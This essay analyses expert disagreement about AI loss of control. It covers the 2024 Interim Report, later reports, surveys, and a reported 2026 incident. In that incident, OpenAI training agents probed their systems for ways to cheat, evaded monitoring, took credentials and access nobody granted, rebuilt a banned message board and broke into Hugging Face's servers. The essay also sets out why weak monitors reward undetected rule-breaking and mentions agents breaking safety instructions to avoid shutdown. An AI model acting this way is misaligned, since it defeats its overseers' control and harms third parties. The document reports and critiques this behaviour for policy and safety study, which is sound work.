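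OpenAI also found that during one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this behaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why that can happen. Suppose breaking a safety rule raises an agent's expected reward for a task by 10 points, a monitor catches 5% of violations, and the agent loses 100 points each time it is caught. The expected penalty is only 5 points, so training favours breaking the rule. Further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. This analysis complicates the objection that developers do not choose goals at random, because a non-random training process can still push agents towards the wrong goal.

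Who or what was at fault is disputed. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN Panel named three conditions that had coincided: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

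In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply that the system did what its developers had built it to do. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach that goal, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want the focus on the company's liability, and they warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its intentions.

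Their warning is fair, but the argument about control depends only on agents behaving in ways that developers did not want and find hard to stop, whether or not the agents have intentions. A company's negligence is also compatible with objective gaming, which one would expect from a badly chosen goal. OpenAI's follow-up test supports the emphasis on the environment, since models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. But Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to the Center for AI Safety.

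The evidence that agents resist interference is more mixed. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that could help the whole group, which is power-seeking as the mathematical models define it. When OpenAI rebuilt the system that carried their messages, agents had a new message board within days. But they were getting around restrictions, which is different from resisting shutdown. Other agents refused to take part, and some disrupted the transfer of private data.

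Delegation played only a small role, because nobody had put these agents in charge of important decisions, and they took access that nobody had granted. But human oversight did fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

The harm was reversible. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and OpenAI halted the tests and deactivated the main model. This was not loss of control by the Interim Report's definition, because people could constrain the agents once they understood what was happening. The UN Panel cautioned that this success does not guarantee that people could constrain agents that are more capable and harder to monitor. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have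 alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had by then used the findings of its investigation to improve its monitoring, so the estimate does not show that its July monitors would have done as well. The system also reads a model's written reasoning, so it would be less useful against a model that left its plans out of that reasoning.

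## How did the report present the experts' disagreement, and has it narrowed?

The Interim Report described "broad agreement" among experts that the AI systems known in 2024 "pose no significant loss of control risk, due to their limited capabilities". Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control "implausible", others thought it "likely", and others counted it among "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity".

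The Interim Report did not estimate how many experts were in each camp. It also did not specify what probability separates "implausible" from "low-likelihood", so someone who put the chance at 1% could belong to either camp. The labels also make the policy dispute look wider than it may be, because people who think the risk is likely and people who think it is unlikely but severe could support the same precautions.

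### What the experts were arguing about

The likelihood of losing control depends on whether and when sufficiently capable agents will exist, and whether safeguards will be ready by then. The Interim Report treated all of these questions as open and said it was unclear whether the necessary safety research would take many years.

Two experts can give the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that capable agents will arrive by 2040 and a 5% chance that safeguards would fail if they did. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents will arrive by then and a 45% chance that safeguards would fail if they did. Both put the risk at 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05 and 0.1 × 0.45), so both would be in the "low-likelihood" camp. If capable agents arrive, Ana's estimate rises to 5% and Ben's to 45%. Progress in AI should therefore change some experts' estimates much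 more than others'.

The Interim Report said the disagreement was difficult to resolve because experts had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was, or when the relevant capabilities might arrive. Two months later, Arvind Narayanan, one of the report's senior advisers, described a closely related problem in an essay with Sayash Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no sufficiently similar past cases and no theory from which to calculate a probability. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no good evidence that such judgement is reliable here.

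The writers took a milder view. They wrote that expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance, but it cannot replace research", and repeated the second half at the end of the section. This is sensible, but it applies as much to experts who call loss of control implausible as to those who call it likely, because the former have no better method.

### Whom the writers cited

On the side of concern, the writers relied on three works from 2023 and a public statement.

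- Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They wanted large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treated "rogue AIs" as one of four sources of catastrophe. The others were malicious use, competitive races and accidents within organisations.
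- Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA*, sorted large-scale risks by who is responsible for them. In one of their stories, companies automate more and more of their work until the automated firms mainly serve one another and people can no longer stop them.

These works describe how people could lose control but do not establish how likely that is. The Interim Report was right to call such scenarios broad and hypothetical.

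The statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised in 2023, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several hundred AI researchers signed it. The Interim Report pointed out that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and someone could have signed it while worrying mainly about engineered pandemics. The 2025 Report was less careful and listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign. That is surely true of some signatories, but it does not follow from the text they signed.

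The report cited two works for the sceptics' claim that researchers had made little progress towards the kinds of AI that others feared, but neither work is mainly about control.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. For example, it needs huge amounts of data and has trouble telling causes from correlations. Marcus concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence. His conclusion doesn't address whether people could control such a system. He also signed a March 2023 open letter that included the question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", so a person can doubt deep learning and still worry about control.

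In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell blamed decades of overconfident predictions partly on "our limited understanding of the nature and complexity of intelligence itself". In Mitchell's view, one common mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Another is to imagine that intelligence can be separated from the emotions, desires and common sense that shape human goals.

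That last point does bear on control, because if Mitchell is right, an agent may be unable to plan brilliantly while missing what people obviously meant. This is the best argument in either work against the scenarios the Interim Report described, but the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 counts against it. Most of the agents involved kept attacking another company even though they already had an acceptable answer.

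Even in May 2024 the two works were poor evidence for a claim about recent progress, since both are older than ChatGPT. Better sceptical sources were available. Mitchell had argued against Bengio in a June 2023 public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. Raji and colleagues, whose paper the report cites on product failures, had also called fears of losing control premature.

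A more direct argument for doubt is that people will have many chances to notice a dangerous system and intervene in time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2026) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It is stronger than doubts about capability because it still applies if very capable agents are developed. The Interim Report mentioned safeguards as an open question but cited nobody who thought they would suffice.

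Each of the three works expressing concern had at least one author who also contributed to the Interim Report, with Bengio and several others on one, Mazeika on another, and Russell on the third. Neither Marcus nor Mitchell contributed. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and doubters like Narayanan and Raji also contributed to the report. But the overlap may help explain why only the concerned side was represented by recent sources that directly address the disputed question.

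### What surveys say

The report cited a large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, as evidence that some researchers now expected advanced agents sooner. It gave none of the survey's figures, although one of the questions was directly about control.

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

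They also asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and put differently worded questions to different groups of respondents:

| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16% |
| Chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

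The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. A typical respondent would fit the Interim Report's camp that sees loss of control as "low-likelihood" but severe, though readers of the report could not have known this. The figures exclude non-catastrophic loss of control, so the same respondents should consider loss of control of any kind at least as likely.

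But the answers are inconsistent. Inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high, perhaps because the question made respondents think of a particular danger. The answers on timing are also inconsistent. When the researchers asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

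Only about 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. The survey is therefore bad evidence of how large the risk of extinction is, though it is good evidence that concern about it was not confined to a fringe in 2023.

Two other studies looked at why experts disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

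The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. The groups were closer about the next thousand years, over which the concerned group gave a broader set of very bad outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could transform the world.

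*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a "controllable tool" and another that saw it as an "uncontrollable agent". Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know basic AI safety concepts, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

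Field found that the least concerned experts also tended to know these concepts least well. Their lack of concern could be the cause of their unfamiliarity rather than the result, since people who find a risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent eight weeks on the subject and barely changed their views, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole disagreement, though it may explain some casual dismissals of the risk.

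### Was the report too negative?

The Interim Report printed an objection from one member of its Expert Advisory Panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who found its general tone "excessively negative". Seoighe acknowledged that the report described the future as undecided, but feared that its language could make the outlook seem "bleak no matter what steps are taken" and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously. Seoighe also asked for more on generative AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

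The objection was to the whole report, and it fits the part on loss of control poorly. That part calls the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times and takes up about three of the 27 pages in the chapter on risks. But the report's scope made a gloomy tone likely, since the writers set out to cover risks and did not try to assess the benefits comprehensively. The other Panel members' silence is only weak evidence that they agreed with the tone, because noting a differing view was optional.

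Someone more worried about AI could complain that the Interim Report understated the risk. In their own paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote openly about the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, but the Interim Report's key points on loss of control mentioned neither outcome. The 2025 Report's key points mentioned both, but said that only "some experts" considered them credible.

Critics of this debate often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but remained at least as worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public opinion, so they don't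 rule out governments moving money and staff from immediate harms to existential risk.

### How the definition changed

The Interim Report's successors and the UN Panel each defined loss of control differently:

| Document | What counts as loss of control | Stated views on likelihood | Does the Hugging Face incident count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | Implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe | No |
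| 2025 Report, January 2025 | One or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe | No |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | The same, but regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention given the severity | No |
| UN Panel's brief, September 2026 | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | No prediction of severe loss of control | Arguably, while it lasted |

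The changes in the third column may not reflect a change in experts' views. "Low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood" in 2025, and the 2026 report merged the two worried camps. The reports do not cite a new survey showing that experts had changed their minds. The 2026 wording is better for policy because it divides experts by whether they think the risk deserves attention, but it hides the difference between those who expect disaster and those who only want precautions against it.

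The UN Panel's definition of loss of control is much wider than the Interim Report's. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) requires neither a failure of society as a whole nor any lasting effect. If a company cannot reliably stop an agent on Monday but switches it off on Tuesday, Monday can count as a loss of control. Loss of control has never happened under the Interim Report's definition but has arguably happened several times under the Panel's, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI has escaped human control.

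The Panel's definition would have allowed a stronger claim, but the Panel wrote only that the *risk factors* for loss of control had come together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* similarly treats the agents' unauthorised access to the internet and to Hugging Face's servers as one of several warning indicators.

People also use "rogue" in different senses. The Foundation for American Innovation called the incident an early example of an AI system that had "gone rogue", although the models never left OpenAI's computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, so by his definition the agents misbehaved but were not rogue.

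The definitions have in one respect become narrower in practice. The Interim Report discussed heavy delegation to AI together with resistance by AI agents. The 2025 Report called these "passive" and "active" loss of control and concentrated on the active kind. The 2026 Report limited its section on loss of control to the active kind and covered scenarios similar to the passive kind only partly, under risks to human autonomy. A government that let AI decide who receives benefits, and gradually lost the ability to check those decisions, would fit the 2024 discussion better than the 2026 one.

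### Where experts stood in late 2026

In 2024, experts broadly agreed on only one point, that current systems posed no immediate risk of losing control. That conclusion has become less secure. The 2026 Report still found no immediate risk from current systems, but seven months later the United Nations Panel concluded that stopping the July agents was "no assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents today. The change comes partly from the wider definition and partly from the evidence. The stated reason for confidence in 2024 was that systems had limited capabilities, and that reason is much weaker now.

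Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, and at least three other members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran) contributed to the Interim Report. Because of this overlap, the Panel's conclusion is not a fully independent check on the earlier work, and a more worried group taking over can't by itself explain the change.

Experts have less room to disagree about whether capable agents will come. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The claim that researchers have made little progress towards such agents, for which the Interim Report cited Marcus and Mitchell, is no longer tenable. The Panel also reported laboratory tests in which agents broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown, so this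 behaviour is no longer hypothetical.

People still disagree about what such behaviour means. The UN Panel wrote that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson instead blamed OpenAI's choices. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote a newspaper column criticising the use of human terms to describe the incident. She was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". These objections concern how the behaviour is explained and described, and they do not show that more capable agents would be easy to stop.

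The timing of loss of control remains as uncertain as before. The 2025 and 2026 Reports both called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The organisation has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its position is not evidence that the incident changed sceptics' minds. The UN Panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

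The hardest disagreement is over safeguards. The Panel considers the traditional model of safeguarding to be "unravelling", but a defender of the checkpoints argument can reply that people did stop the agents, with limited damage. Both have a point, because one checkpoint failed when OpenAI's staff dismissed an alert weeks before the breach, and another worked when they later shut down the main model. Someone like Ben, who doubted that capable agents would arrive, should be far more worried than in 2024. For someone like Ana, who expected the agents and trusted the safeguards, the evidence is mixed.
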